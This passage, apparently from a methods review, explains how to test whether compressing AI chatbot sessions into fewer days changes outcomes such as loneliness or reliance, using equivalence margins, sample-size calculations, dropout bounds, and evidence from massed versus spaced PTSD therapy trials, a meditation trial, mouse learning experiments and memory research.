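Participants' use of other AI systems is the hardest part to control. In the invented factorial, suppose each session adds 0.5 points and days add nothing, but everyone also uses another chatbot for one session every second day. The group with 5 assigned sessions in 5 days averages 2.5 extra sessions and scores 3.75. The group with 5 assigned sessions in 20 days has 10 extra sessions and scores 7.5. A researcher who counts only the assigned sessions would attribute the doubled score to elapsed time, when it came entirely from the extra sessions. The waiting group would reveal part of the problem, because it would improve without any assigned sessions.

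A complete ban on other AI is hard to enforce because search engines and office software include it. Researchers can instead ask people to avoid only the kind of use under study, such as companionship or language practice, and can recruit people who already do little of it. They should measure outside use the same way in every arm, with device records where participants agree and short questionnaires where they don't. Removing people who broke the rule undoes the random assignment, because someone with five days between sessions has more reason to open another chatbot than someone with four sessions a day. The people left in the spaced arm would be unusually patient.

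## How can a study show that timing makes no difference?

Small studies often find no significant difference between the average scores of a massed arm and a spaced arm even when the schedules have different effects, so a nonsignificant result isn't enough to show that timing makes no difference.

Suppose 50 people have 20 sessions in 5 days, another 50 have them in 20 days, and the 5-day group scores 0.2 standard deviations lower on a test. (The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. For IQ it is 15 points.) This difference isn't statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.6 standard deviations worse to 0.2 better, so the schedules may be equally good or the 5-day one may be much worse. If it were worse by 0.3 standard deviations, a study of this size would find no significant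 difference about two times in three.

In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles, from ten journals, that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of such articles treated the result as showing no effect. None of the 599 stated the smallest effect that would have mattered, which readers need to know to judge whether an effect is small enough to ignore.

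### Testing against a margin

Researchers can show that any difference between the effects of two schedules is smaller than an amount they agreed in advance to treat as negligible, called the *equivalence margin*. No sample can show that the effects are exactly the same. The usual method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake. It is common in drug research, where companies must show that two formulations of a drug behave alike.

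With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, one test starts from the assumption that the massed arm is worse by at least 0.2, and the other that it is better by at least 0.2. If the researchers can reject both at the 5 percent level, they conclude that the true difference lies within the margin. Equivalently, they can check whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.2 and +0.2. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error on its own side. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5 percent, since the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

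Combining this procedure with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). The table shows an invented example of each.

| 90 percent interval for the difference | Conclusion with a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.15 | Equivalent, with no significant difference |
| 0.05 to 0.17 | Significantly different, but by a negligible amount |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | Significantly different, and possibly by an amount that matters |
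| −0.10 to 0.40 | Undecided |

The first and last rows would both appear in a conventional paper as "no significant difference".

A *non-inferiority* test uses only one of the two limits. Therapists who want to offer a faster treatment need to know only that it isn't much worse. Dell, Sbisa and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy on PTSD*, therefore tested only whether two weeks of therapy left patients more than 7 points worse off on an 80-point scale than ten weeks did. A researcher who wants to use a five-day study to predict the effects of a longer one needs both limits, because overestimating the effect would be as misleading as underestimating it.

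### How many people an equivalence test needs

For two equal arms, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, a 5 percent error rate in each test, and an 80 percent chance of success if the schedules truly don't differ, the number of people in each arm is

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.2² ≈ 428

The formula follows from the confidence interval. With n people per arm, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the estimate must be at least that far inside each limit. If the schedules are equal, the estimate falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80 percent of the time. The margin therefore has to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors. Solving 0.2 = 2.927 × √(2/n) gives n ≈ 428.4, which Lakens rounds up to 429.

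Halving the margin to 0.1 quadruples the required sample to 1,713 people per arm, while a margin of 0.3 requires only 191. These figures assume no true difference between the schedules. If the schedules really differ by 0.1, still within the 0.2 margin, a study with 429 people per arm has only a 43 percent chance of showing equivalence. Restoring that chance to 80 percent requires about 1,240 people per arm.

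By the same formula, trials of a few hundred people can rule out only large effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 participants as finding that chatbot use had "no overall effect" on loneliness or social health compared with word games. If 183 people were split equally into two groups, the margin would have to be about 0.43 standard deviations for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence on final scores. A non-significant result from a trial of that size can't by itself support a claim of no effect.

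Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring the outcome before the first session and adjusting for it. If the first and final scores correlate at 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, from 429 to 219 per arm. Dropout increases the number they have to recruit. *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)*, the protocol for a six-month trial, allows for losing 35 percent of participants. At that rate, a study has to start with 660 people per arm to finish with 429.

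### Why a difference of differences needs four times as many

In a factorial study with two session counts and two durations, everyone contributes to both main comparisons. Testing whether duration matters on average therefore takes 429 people at each duration, or 858 in total, rather than 429 in each of the four groups. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* gives this rule and recommends that researchers state whether their calculation assumes that the two factors work independently.

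That assumption is important here. If a longer period raises scores by 0.3 with 5 sessions and lowers them by 0.3 with 20, the average effect of days is zero and a large study will declare the durations equivalent. To detect this, researchers have to subtract one difference from the other, and the result is much less precise. With N people in total and a standard deviation of σ, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) compares the standard errors:

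Main effect, from two groups of N/2: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Difference of differences, from four groups of N/4: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of a difference of differences is twice that of a main effect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, estimating a difference of differences as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many people. Detecting a main effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80 percent power takes about 785 people in total, and detecting a difference of differences of the same size takes about 3,140. If the difference of differences is half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect.

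In the earlier invented example where sessions and days reinforce each other, the average effect of the extra sessions is 3.75 points and the difference of differences is 2.5, so detecting the difference of differences takes nine times as many people as detecting the average effect. In simulations, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001, *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*) found the same factor of four when the two effects were equally large, and a factor of 100 or more when the difference of differences was under a fifth of the average effect.

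Some researchers avoid this difficulty by testing each duration separately. If extra sessions have a significant effect over 20 days but not over 5, they conclude that timing matters. But the 5-day result may have narrowly missed significance, so this repeats the mistake of treating a non-significant effect as zero. When Brookes and colleagues simulated trials in which the treatment worked equally well in both subgroups, separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7 to 66 percent of cases. A direct test of the difference did so in 5 percent, the expected rate.

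### Choosing a margin for loneliness or reliance

A good margin reflects the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision or experience. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports a margin for back pain that came from patients, who say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale.

Loneliness researchers haven't even agreed on which scale to use. *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025), which the consultancy Alma Economics wrote for the British government, found no evidence in the academic literature for ranking the scales by how well they capture change over time. The choice of scale can decide the result of an equivalence test. In *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, four weeks of friendly calls reduced loneliness by 0.48 standard deviations on the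 UCLA scale and 0.17 on the De Jong scale. If the equivalence margin were 0.2, the first estimate would be far outside it and the second inside.

Without an accepted figure, researchers have used several substitutes:

- *Reliable change.* *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, a study of online therapy, counts a fall of about 2.7 to 2.9 points as a real improvement on a scale from 9 to 36. This is how far one person's score must move before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. It is too wide for comparing averages, which are much more precise than individual scores.
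- *Half a standard deviation.* *Improvements in health-related quality of life are maintained long-term* uses this for a questionnaire with no published threshold. Few AI trials would find an effect that large, so almost any two schedules would pass.
- *A conventional small effect.* *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* uses 0.1 standard deviations after finding no better basis. This is strict, but it requires thousands of participants.
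- *What the study can afford.* Lakens suggests this when theory and practice offer no guide. With 100 people per arm the margin is 0.41, which at least makes plain how little the study can rule out.

A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* set the limits at ±0.6 standard deviations and found equivalence in every comparison.

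For compression, the margin should also be well below the effect of the sessions. Suppose 20 spaced sessions reduce loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations compared with waiting, and 20 massed sessions reduce it by only 0.05. The schedules differ by 0.15, so researchers using a margin of 0.2 in a large enough study would conclude that they are equivalent, even though massing the sessions removed three-quarters of the benefit. Researchers therefore need an estimate of the effect against a waiting group before choosing a margin.

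A margin can also come from theory. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) imagine testing whether a drug weakens muscle by changing its acidity. Earlier work suggests that acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to weaken muscle, so they set the margin at 0.1. The same reasoning applies to the warm model in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If its loss of appeal depended only on time, people who had all 20 sessions in four days should rate it about 2.8 points higher at the end than people who took four weeks. A margin of 1 point would be narrow enough to reject that explanation. However, if people's changes in rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the test would need 1,713 people per arm, and the original trial had only about 2,000 in total.

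A margin for reliance may be easier to agree on when the study measures behaviour rather than a questionnaire score. Researchers could give everyone a task in which the AI makes a mistake and measure what share of people accept the wrong answer. An employer or a regulator can say whether a difference of 5 percentage points would matter to them. If about 30 percent of people accept the wrong answer, showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 1,440 people per arm with one task each, and fewer if each person does several. Researchers should publish the whole confidence interval so that readers who prefer a stricter margin can apply it.

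### When one arm loses more people

Longer schedules leave more time for people to get bored, fall ill or change jobs. In the therapy trial by Dell and colleagues, 16.9 percent of patients dropped out after starting the ten-week treatment, compared with 4.8 percent in the two-week version.

Comparing only the people who finish can make two schedules with the same effect look different. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in each arm gain 5 points from the AI and the other 20 gain nothing, so the true average is 4 points in both. Everybody finishes in the short arm, but in the long arm the 20 who gain nothing give up, and the remaining people average 5. Spacing therefore appears to add a point, because the people the AI didn't help have dropped out of the comparison.

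Researchers should compare everyone by the schedule they were assigned, and still ask people who stop having sessions for their final answers. For those who don't reply, Dell and colleagues estimated the missing scores from other recorded information, separately in each arm. This works if the people with missing scores resemble measured people with the same records. It can fail if people left because of how the sessions were affecting them and the records don't show this.

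*Bounds* show how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose 5 percent of the massed arm and 17 percent of the spaced arm never take the reliance test, and 30 percent of those who take it in each arm accept the wrong answer. The massed arm's true rate is 28.5 percent if none of its missing people would have accepted the wrong answer, and 33.5 percent if all of them would have. The spaced arm's range is 24.9 to 41.9 percent. The massed arm's rate could therefore be anywhere from 13.4 points lower than the spaced arm's to 8.6 points higher, before allowing for chance.

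Researchers can narrow this range by assuming that anyone who would have stayed for the long schedule would also have stayed for the short one. For every 100 people assigned to each arm, 95 take the test in the massed arm and 83 in the spaced arm, so the massed arm includes 12 people who would have dropped out under the long schedule. Researchers can't identify those 12, but they can calculate the extremes. If all 12 accepted the wrong answer, removing them lowers the massed arm's rate to 19.9 percent. If all 12 rejected it, removing them raises the rate to 34.3 percent. The spaced arm's rate is 30 percent, so the difference is between −10.1 and +4.3 points. This range is still too wide to show that the arms differ by less than a 5-point margin, and it applies only to people who would stay under either schedule. Following up with people who drop out is therefore more useful than any later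 calculation.

### When people don't keep to the schedule

Comparing people by assigned schedule preserves the randomisation, but it can favour a finding of equivalence. If people in the spaced arm bunch their sessions together and people in the massed arm spread theirs out, the two arms' schedules and scores become more alike. Researchers running an ordinary trial have a reason to prevent this because it makes an effect harder to find, but in an equivalence trial it helps them get the result they may be hoping for.

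Researchers can correct for this by using the random assignment as an *instrument*, which means dividing the difference in outcomes between the arms by the share of people whose schedule the assignment changed. Suppose 90 percent of the massed arm has its sessions in 5 days, but so does 20 percent of the spaced arm. Assignment then changed the schedule of only 70 percent of people. If the arms differ by 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of the schedule itself is 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.2. The limits of the confidence interval are also divided by 0.7, so an interval of −0.15 to +0.15, which fits within a 0.2 margin, becomes −0.21 to +0.21 and no longer fits. To make up for the lost precision, the study would need about twice as many people.

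The estimate applies to people whose schedule depended on their assignment. It assumes that nobody chose a schedule because it was the opposite of the one assigned, and that assignment affected the outcome only through the timing of the sessions. If people in the massed arm resent getting four reminders a day, even on days when they ignore them, the estimated effect of timing will include any effect of that resentment.

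Skipped and added sessions are harder to correct for because they change the number of sessions as well as their timing. Two arms provide only one random comparison, which can't separate two effects. A factorial study provides two. In the invented study with 5 or 20 sessions over 5 or 20 days, suppose assignment to the higher count leads people to have 12 more sessions instead of 15. Assignment to the longer period adds 15 days, but people also skip two more sessions. If each session adds 0.5 points and days add nothing, the groups with more assigned sessions score 6 points higher and the groups with more days score 1 point lower. Taken at face value, the second result suggests that a longer period is harmful. With *a* as the effect of a session and *b* as the effect of a day, the two comparisons give

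12a = 6

15b − 2a = −1

so a is 0.5 and b is zero. This assumes that every session and every day adds the same amount, which is a strong assumption if early sessions teach more than later ones.

### Questionnaires have a schedule too

Answering questions about loneliness may affect how lonely people feel. *Research on the measurement of loneliness* warns that the questions can set off emotional reactions, and that some people who run loneliness programmes worry about the effect of the questions' negative wording. A study that asks such questions repeatedly therefore exposes participants to the questions as well as the AI sessions, and the questions have their own number and spacing.

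*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* measured loneliness at the start, in surveys during the trial and on day 21. If a study with a 5-day arm and a 20-day arm measured loneliness weekly, the short arm would answer once during its sessions and the long arm about three times. If participants answered after every session, both arms would answer 20 times, but the short arm would do so four times a day. Neither schedule matches the arms on both the number and the spacing of questionnaires.

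The simplest remedy is to give questionnaires less often and at the same points in both arms, counting from the start of the study. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup* (2026) matched the survey occasions in a trial of a single chatbot session. The control group filled in its own feedback survey on the day the others talked to the chatbot. Dell and colleagues assessed both arms 4 and 12 weeks after treatment began. This equalised the assessments but not the test delay, because one treatment took eight weeks longer. Researchers who split the massed arm between two test dates can give each half the same number of questionnaires as the spaced arm.

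If a study needs ratings after every session, the researchers can randomly assign some participants in each arm to answer only at the start and the end. Comparing their final scores with those of participants who answered throughout shows how the extra questionnaires affected scores. If the questionnaires changed scores by the same amount in both arms, they don't affect the comparison between schedules. Checking this requires estimating another difference of differences, so a small study can detect only a large distortion.

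## When has the same number of sessions worked as well in less time?

The closest tests of compression in people come from psychotherapy. A course of therapy is a series of conversations meant to change how someone feels, and researchers have randomly assigned patients to have the same conversations over two weeks or over two months or more. But a therapist follows a manual with a planned first and last session, while most people who talk to an AI system have no such plan. Patients also want the change being studied, which is relief from a disorder, whereas nobody starts using an AI system in order to become reliant on it or attached to it.

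Even in therapy such comparisons are rare. *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders* (Juul, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2023) screened more than 31,000 records, found 19 randomised trials of shorter and longer versions of the same therapy, and rated all of them at high risk of bias. Most of the longer versions also had more sessions, such as 16 in 18 weeks against 8 in 8 weeks, so those trials can't separate the number of sessions from elapsed time. Only four compared the same number of sessions over different periods. One had 34 patients, enough to show equivalence only within about one standard deviation. Another treated depression, where the schedule did change the result.

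The remaining two trials treated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in military personnel and veterans. Foa, McLean and colleagues compared two weeks of treatment with eight in Texas, in *Effect of Prolonged Exposure Therapy Delivered Over 2 Weeks vs 8 Weeks* (2018). Dell and colleagues compared two weeks with ten in Australia and published a one-year follow-up in *Massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD in military personnel* (2023). The meditation-app trial by Riordan and colleagues resembles these two but varied something other than the number of weeks.

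| Trial | Schedules | Test date | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foa and colleagues | 10 sessions in 2 or 8 weeks | 2 weeks after treatment ended | 2.3 points on a 51-point scale | Difference 0.79, massed at most 2.29 worse |
| Same trial, later test | As above | 12 weeks after treatment ended | 2.3 points | Difference 0.55, massed at most 2.05 worse |
| Dell and colleagues | 10 sessions in 2 or 10 weeks | 12 weeks after treatment began | 7 points on an 80-point scale | Difference 0.94, 95 percent interval −4.19 to 6.07 |
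| Same trial, later test | As above | 12 months after treatment began | 7 points | 95 percent interval −6.82 to 3.92 |
| Riordan and colleagues | 14 sessions of 20 minutes or 28 of 10 minutes, both in 2 weeks | End of the 2 weeks | None in the abstract | No significant difference |

### Two weeks against eight

In prolonged exposure therapy, patients repeatedly recount a traumatic memory and, between sessions, approach safe situations they have been avoiding. Foa and colleagues gave service members who had returned from Iraq or Afghanistan ten sessions over either two or eight weeks. Two weeks after treatment ended, average symptom scores had fallen by about 7 points in both groups, from about 25 before treatment.

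Massed therapy passed the non-inferiority test by only a hundredth of a point, and the margin of 2.3 points was generous. Massed patients improved by 3.7 points more than a comparison group that had only a weekly phone call from a therapist for four weeks. A schedule could therefore lose over 60 percent of that benefit and still count as non-inferior. The best estimates of the loss were much smaller, at 0.79 points and later 0.55.

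Another group had ten sessions over eight weeks of present-centred therapy, in which patients discuss everyday problems but not the trauma. They improved as much as the patients who had exposure therapy over the same eight weeks. According to CDMRP's *Effect of Prolonged Exposure Therapy on PTSD Symptom Severity in Military Personnel* (2018), a summary from the US defence research programme that funded the work, exposure therapy had the better results after six months among patients whose symptoms had been severe at the start. Regular conversation with an attentive therapist may have been what helped the others.

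Present-centred therapy is also the treatment in the trial that most resembles talking to a companion chatbot, but Foa and colleagues tested it only on the eight-week schedule. Fitting the same number of sessions into less time may work less well for it than for exposure therapy, because patients can recount a traumatic memory every day, while the everyday problems they discuss in present-centred therapy take time to occur.

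### Two weeks against ten

The Texas trial took place at one clinic with three therapists. Dell and colleagues tested whether the result would hold in ordinary practice at 12 clinics across Australia. They randomised 138 people and analysed 134. Both arms were due to have ten 90-minute sessions. By week 12, average symptoms had fallen by 14.7 points in the massed arm and 13.8 in the standard one.

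Both ends of the interval in the table are within the 7-point margin, so the result would pass an equivalence test as well as the one-sided test that Dell and colleagues planned. That conclusion depends heavily on the margin, though. In standard deviations, the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.34, so a margin of 0.2 would leave the question undecided. *The efficacy of 90 min versus 60 min sessions of prolonged exposure*, a trial of session length in 160 US service members, used a margin of 4.69 points on the same symptom scale, and the Australian result would have failed a test with that margin.

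Both arms were assigned the same number of sessions but probably didn't complete the same number. Counting people who never began, 25.4 percent of the standard arm failed to complete treatment, compared with 9.5 percent of the massed arm, and completion required only seven of the ten sessions. In Texas, too, more people dropped out during the longer schedule (24.8 percent against 13.6), so daily sessions evidently didn't drive these patients away. CDMRP also reports slightly fewer adverse events there on the massed schedule, 96 against 115.

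The difference in completion rates complicates the comparison. If the therapy were worth 14 points to people who complete it and nothing to anyone else, the massed arm would lead by about 2 points just because more of its patients completed. Equal averages would then mean that the massed schedule worked slightly less well for those who stayed. The trial can't show whether this happened, because Dell and colleagues didn't invite people who had left treatment to the later assessments.

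### What the test dates add

Foa and colleagues scheduled their tests from the end of treatment. Dell and colleagues scheduled theirs from the start, although they describe the main result in their abstract as "12 weeks-post therapy". At week 12, their massed patients had finished treatment about ten weeks earlier, and their standard patients two or three weeks earlier.

If symptoms had eased with time regardless of the sessions, the two Australian arms would have had similar outcomes but the Texas arms would not, because the Texas spaced patients were tested after ten weeks and the massed patients after only four. If the sessions had helped but the benefit had worn off quickly, the Texas arms would have had similar outcomes and the Australian massed arm would have done worse than the spaced arm. Both trials found similar outcomes in both arms, which best fits the explanation that the sessions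 helped and the benefit lasted. However, the margins are too wide to rule out modest recovery with time or modest fading, and the trials used different patients and scales.

The Texas figures also allow a rough comparison at similar times since the start of treatment. The average improvement was 6.3 points at week 14 for the massed treatment, twelve weeks after it ended, and 7.3 points at week 10 for the spaced treatment, two weeks after it ended. The one-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either trial, though it would be about a seventh of the improvement if it were real.

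At an earlier assessment in Australia, in week 4, the massed patients had finished all ten sessions and the standard patients had had four or five. By then 46.7 percent of the massed arm and 40.7 percent of the standard arm no longer met the criteria for PTSD, a much smaller gap than would be expected if every session helped equally and nothing else did. The early sessions may do most of the good, or something besides the sessions may have been helping both groups. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a larger gap, since a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points in favour of the standard arm to 23 in favour of the massed one.

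In the ten weeks before the main test, the massed patients in Australia were also encouraged to keep doing the real-life exercises from their treatment. Therapists phoned patients one, three and six weeks after the last session to encourage this. Massed patients were due all three calls before the week-12 test, while a standard patient who finished on time would have had only the first. So the trial fitted the sessions into less time but left massed patients just as many weeks to practise and recover. An AI study that packed a year of weekly conversations into 13 days and tested people on day 14 would take away those weeks as well. The Texas test at week 4 is a better precedent for that design, and massed therapy passed it by a hundredth of a point.

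### Whether the benefit lasts

Theory gave some reason to expect patients to relapse if their sessions were close together. On one influential account, exposure teaches patients a second, safer association that competes with the fear rather than erasing it. Several researchers have argued that this new learning lasts longer when the sessions are spread out, so a difference between the two schedules might appear only months later.

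Dell and colleagues found no sign of a difference between the massed and standard arms after a year. Average symptom scores were 26.5 in the massed arm and 26.8 in the standard arm, and just over half of each arm no longer had PTSD. By then the standard patients had gone about 42 weeks without a session and the massed patients about 50, so the difference in test delay mattered much less than it had at week 12. But about 40 percent of the scores were missing in each arm, and the researchers advise some caution because of this. The lower end of the interval, −6.82, is also very close to the margin of 7. The Texas trial had similar losses, with 43 to 49 percent of each treatment arm gone by six months.

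Another American trial shows why later tests matter. In *Massed vs Intensive Outpatient Prolonged Exposure for Combat-Related Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Peterson, Blount and colleagues (2023) gave 234 military personnel and veterans 15 daily sessions over three weeks. Half had the plain treatment and half had a version with eight additions. One month after treatment, both groups had improved by about 14 points on the scale that the Australian researchers used. Over the next five months the plain group lost 3.2 of those points and the expanded group lost none, so researchers who stopped at one month would have called the treatments equal. Massing can't explain the difference, because both groups were on a massed schedule. A questionnaire that patients filled in themselves also showed no significant difference between the groups.

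### The same minutes in more sessions

Riordan and colleagues asked one group of students to meditate for 20 minutes once a day and the other for 10 minutes twice a day. Over two weeks, both groups were due to meditate for 280 minutes, one in 14 sessions and the other in 28. The researchers call the once-a-day schedule massed, but it has half as many sessions over the same number of days, not the same number of sessions in less time.

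On average the students improved on every outcome, including distress and loneliness, by 0.12 to 0.63 standard deviations. The changes did not differ significantly between the schedules (p = 0.158 to 0.729). The title of a 2022 conference poster on the trial calls the schedules "equally effective", but the paper published in 2024 concludes only that the distribution of practice "may not influence" outcomes for distressed beginners. With 351 people split evenly, a comparison of final scores has an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence only if the margin is at least about 0.31 standard deviations, which is more than twice the smallest improvement.

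The trial also had no group that went without meditation. The researchers recruited students with raised anxiety or depression, and people who join a study when they feel bad often feel somewhat better two weeks later whatever they do. For AI research, the trial is mainly useful as a model for varying session length in an app while checking actual use in the app's records.

### How much of this carries over to AI use

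The PTSD trials support shortening a course of ten sessions from eight or ten weeks to two, with about one session per working day. That is a four- or fivefold compression. Fitting a year of weekly conversations into 13 days would be a more than 25-fold compression and would require four sessions a day, which neither PTSD trial tested. Performance could stay level as the gap between sessions shrinks to a day, then drop sharply at shorter gaps, much as the rabbits' learning did when the gaps between trials became very short.

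Therapists in both trials also followed the same manual on either schedule. An AI tutoring course could keep its content the same across schedules too, but open-ended AI companionship can't.

The participants also had reasons to keep going. The patients wanted relief from a serious disorder and had a therapist expecting them. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, which appears to describe the same students as the meditation trial, reports that they earned $55 for finishing everything, including $15 for completing 80 percent of the meditations. Without such incentives, people might abandon a schedule of daily AI sessions or follow it so inattentively that the sessions no longer resembled ordinary use.

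A harder problem is that neither PTSD trial varied the number of sessions, so five might have worked as well as ten. Some evidence suggests that less treatment can work as well. In the session-length trial, 60-minute sessions were no worse than 90-minute ones by its stricter margin. A review by Juul and colleagues describes a trial of 240 people with borderline personality disorder, in which 52 weekly sessions over a year had no detectable advantage over 26 in half a year. More sessions do sometimes help. In the same review, an online treatment for depression and anxiety worked better with extra booster sessions.

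Whether a compressed schedule is a good substitute also depends on the outcome being measured. Dell and colleagues suggest that seeing a therapist every day may make patients feel more supported and so more committed to the treatment. If so, the massed schedule changed the relationship even though symptoms ended up about the same. That change would be welcome in therapy, but it would bias a study of attachment to a chatbot, because a compressed schedule would overstate how attached people become at an ordinary pace.

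## When has the spacing of sessions changed the result?

Patients with PTSD improved about as much from ten therapy sessions over two weeks as from ten over eight or ten weeks. In other experiments, the same number of repetitions gave very different results depending on the schedule. Long gaps worked better in some and short gaps in others, and the most extreme case comes from mice.

### Mice that learned by the clock

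Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a brief tone meant sugar water was coming. Each trial was one tone followed about a second later by one drop, and the researchers varied the gap between trials. They judged that a mouse had learned when it began to lick between the tone and the drop. After 40 trials, mice with ten-minute gaps made 3.7 of these early licks per second, and mice with one-minute gaps made 1.1.

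The table gives the average number of trials each group needed and multiplies it by the gap.

| Gap between trials | Trials per day | Trials needed to learn | Trials × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the gap between trials was ten minutes instead of 30 seconds, mice needed a twentieth as many trials to learn, but almost the same total time. (These times are the number of trials multiplied by the gap, so they ignore the few seconds each trial took. The averages also leave out three mice that never learned.) On a graph of log trials against log gap, the slope would be 0 if only the number of trials mattered and −1 if only time mattered. Across these four groups, it was −1.06. Within this range, learning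 depended on elapsed time rather than the number of trials, so a mouse could have a tenth as many trials and still learn in about the same time.

Burke and colleagues also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning about rewards, in the brains of some of the mice. A dopamine response to the tone appeared well before the early licking did. The response took 36 trials to appear with one-minute gaps and 3.6 with ten-minute gaps, or 36 minutes in both cases. The gap therefore changed how many trials the mice needed to learn the association, not just how willing they were to lick.

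By the end of training, all three groups of mice licked at about the same rate, but their dopamine responses to the tone differed. The response was 0.31 times the largest response to sugar with one-minute gaps, 0.47 times with ten-minute gaps and 0.98 times with one-hour gaps. A researcher who recorded only licking would have missed this difference.

### Which time mattered to the mice

Mice with longer gaps had fewer trials a day, so they also had more nights to absorb each trial. To test whether the nights helped, Burke and colleagues gave another group six trials a day, the same number as the ten-minute group, but with one-minute gaps. After 40 trials, these mice made only 0.9 early licks per second, compared with 3.7 in the ten-minute group.

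Another group of mice had six trials a day, one minute apart, and then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. This matches the design that compares clustered sessions with evenly spaced ones, because both groups had the same number of trials, days and hours in the apparatus. The clustered mice made 1.7 early licks per second, still less than half the rate of the evenly spaced mice. Elapsed time from the first trial to the last therefore can't explain the result. The result depended on the time between rewards on the same day, and the night before each day's first trial seems to have had little effect.

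Learning speed also depended on the gap between rewards rather than the gap between tones. When only half of the tones brought sugar, mice heard about as many tones before learning but needed 45 rewards instead of 94. They learned roughly twice as much from each reward because they had waited twice as long for it. The gap that mattered was largely the one between rewards of the same kind. Two servings of chocolate milk between trials slowed the ten-minute group only slightly, to 12 trials. The mice would have needed about 27 if learning depended on the time since a reward of any kind.

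Burke and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the brain learns by looking back from each reward. When sugar arrives, the brain updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before sugar. To predict sugar from the tone, it has to convert that estimate using Bayes' rule:

P(sugar after tone) = P(tone before sugar) × P(sugar) / P(tone)

The conversion works only if all the quantities describe the same stretch of the past. The brain updates the overall rates of sugar and tones continuously, but it updates the estimate that looks back from sugar only when sugar arrives. When sugar is rare, each of those updates has to carry more weight for the estimate to keep pace. The amount learned per reward is therefore k × gap, where k is a constant. In a training time T there are T / gap rewards, so the total is

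(T / gap) × (k × gap) = kT

In this model, the length of the gap cancels out, so the training time needed doesn't depend on it. In simulations, the model reproduced the constant training time found in the experiment, while two older models predicted that mice with longer gaps would need more time. The model comes from the same laboratory as the experiment, so an independent test would be valuable.

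Mice might also replay the last trial in their heads during a long gap, which would give them extra practice that the trial count leaves out. Burke and colleagues doubt this because playing other tones every minute did not slow learning, even though it gave the mice many competing events to replay. They accept that replay could still be involved if it favours events that end in a reward.

The rule did not hold for mice with one-hour gaps. It predicts that they would learn in 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6, so they needed well over twice as much time as the other groups. The finding also concerns a very simple association, although it held for electric shocks as well as sugar. Burke and colleagues suggest that repetition may matter more for skills that require fine distinctions, such as telling apart two nearly identical notes.

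### Facts that people remember a year later

Researchers have studied the effect of spacing on human memory much more than its effect on anything else. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, found 317 experiments on it, but very few tested people more than a week after the last study session. Studies that ran for years often made people practise until they reached a set standard in every session. People forget more over a longer gap, so they needed more repetitions to get back to the standard when sessions were further apart.

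Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, avoided this by fixing the amount of review. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). Everyone practised until they had answered each question correctly once. After a gap of between three minutes and 105 days, they went through the whole list twice more, seeing the correct answer each time. They took a final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days later. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 26 combinations of gap and test delay.

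At every test delay, recall improved as the gap grew and then slowly declined.

| Test delay | Best gap among those tested | Best gap by interpolation | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 11 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 21 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 21 days | 27 days | 77% |

Spacing study sessions makes only a small difference to what people recall after a week, but it can double what they recall after ten weeks. As in shorter studies of memory, the best gap between sessions grew with the delay before the test, but it shrank as a share of that delay, from about 40 percent for a one-week delay to 8 percent for a one-year delay. A gap that was too long reduced recall much less than one that was too short. The results cover only people who finished all three parts of the study. More people dropped out at the longer delays,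 but they had known about as many of the facts at the start as those who stayed.

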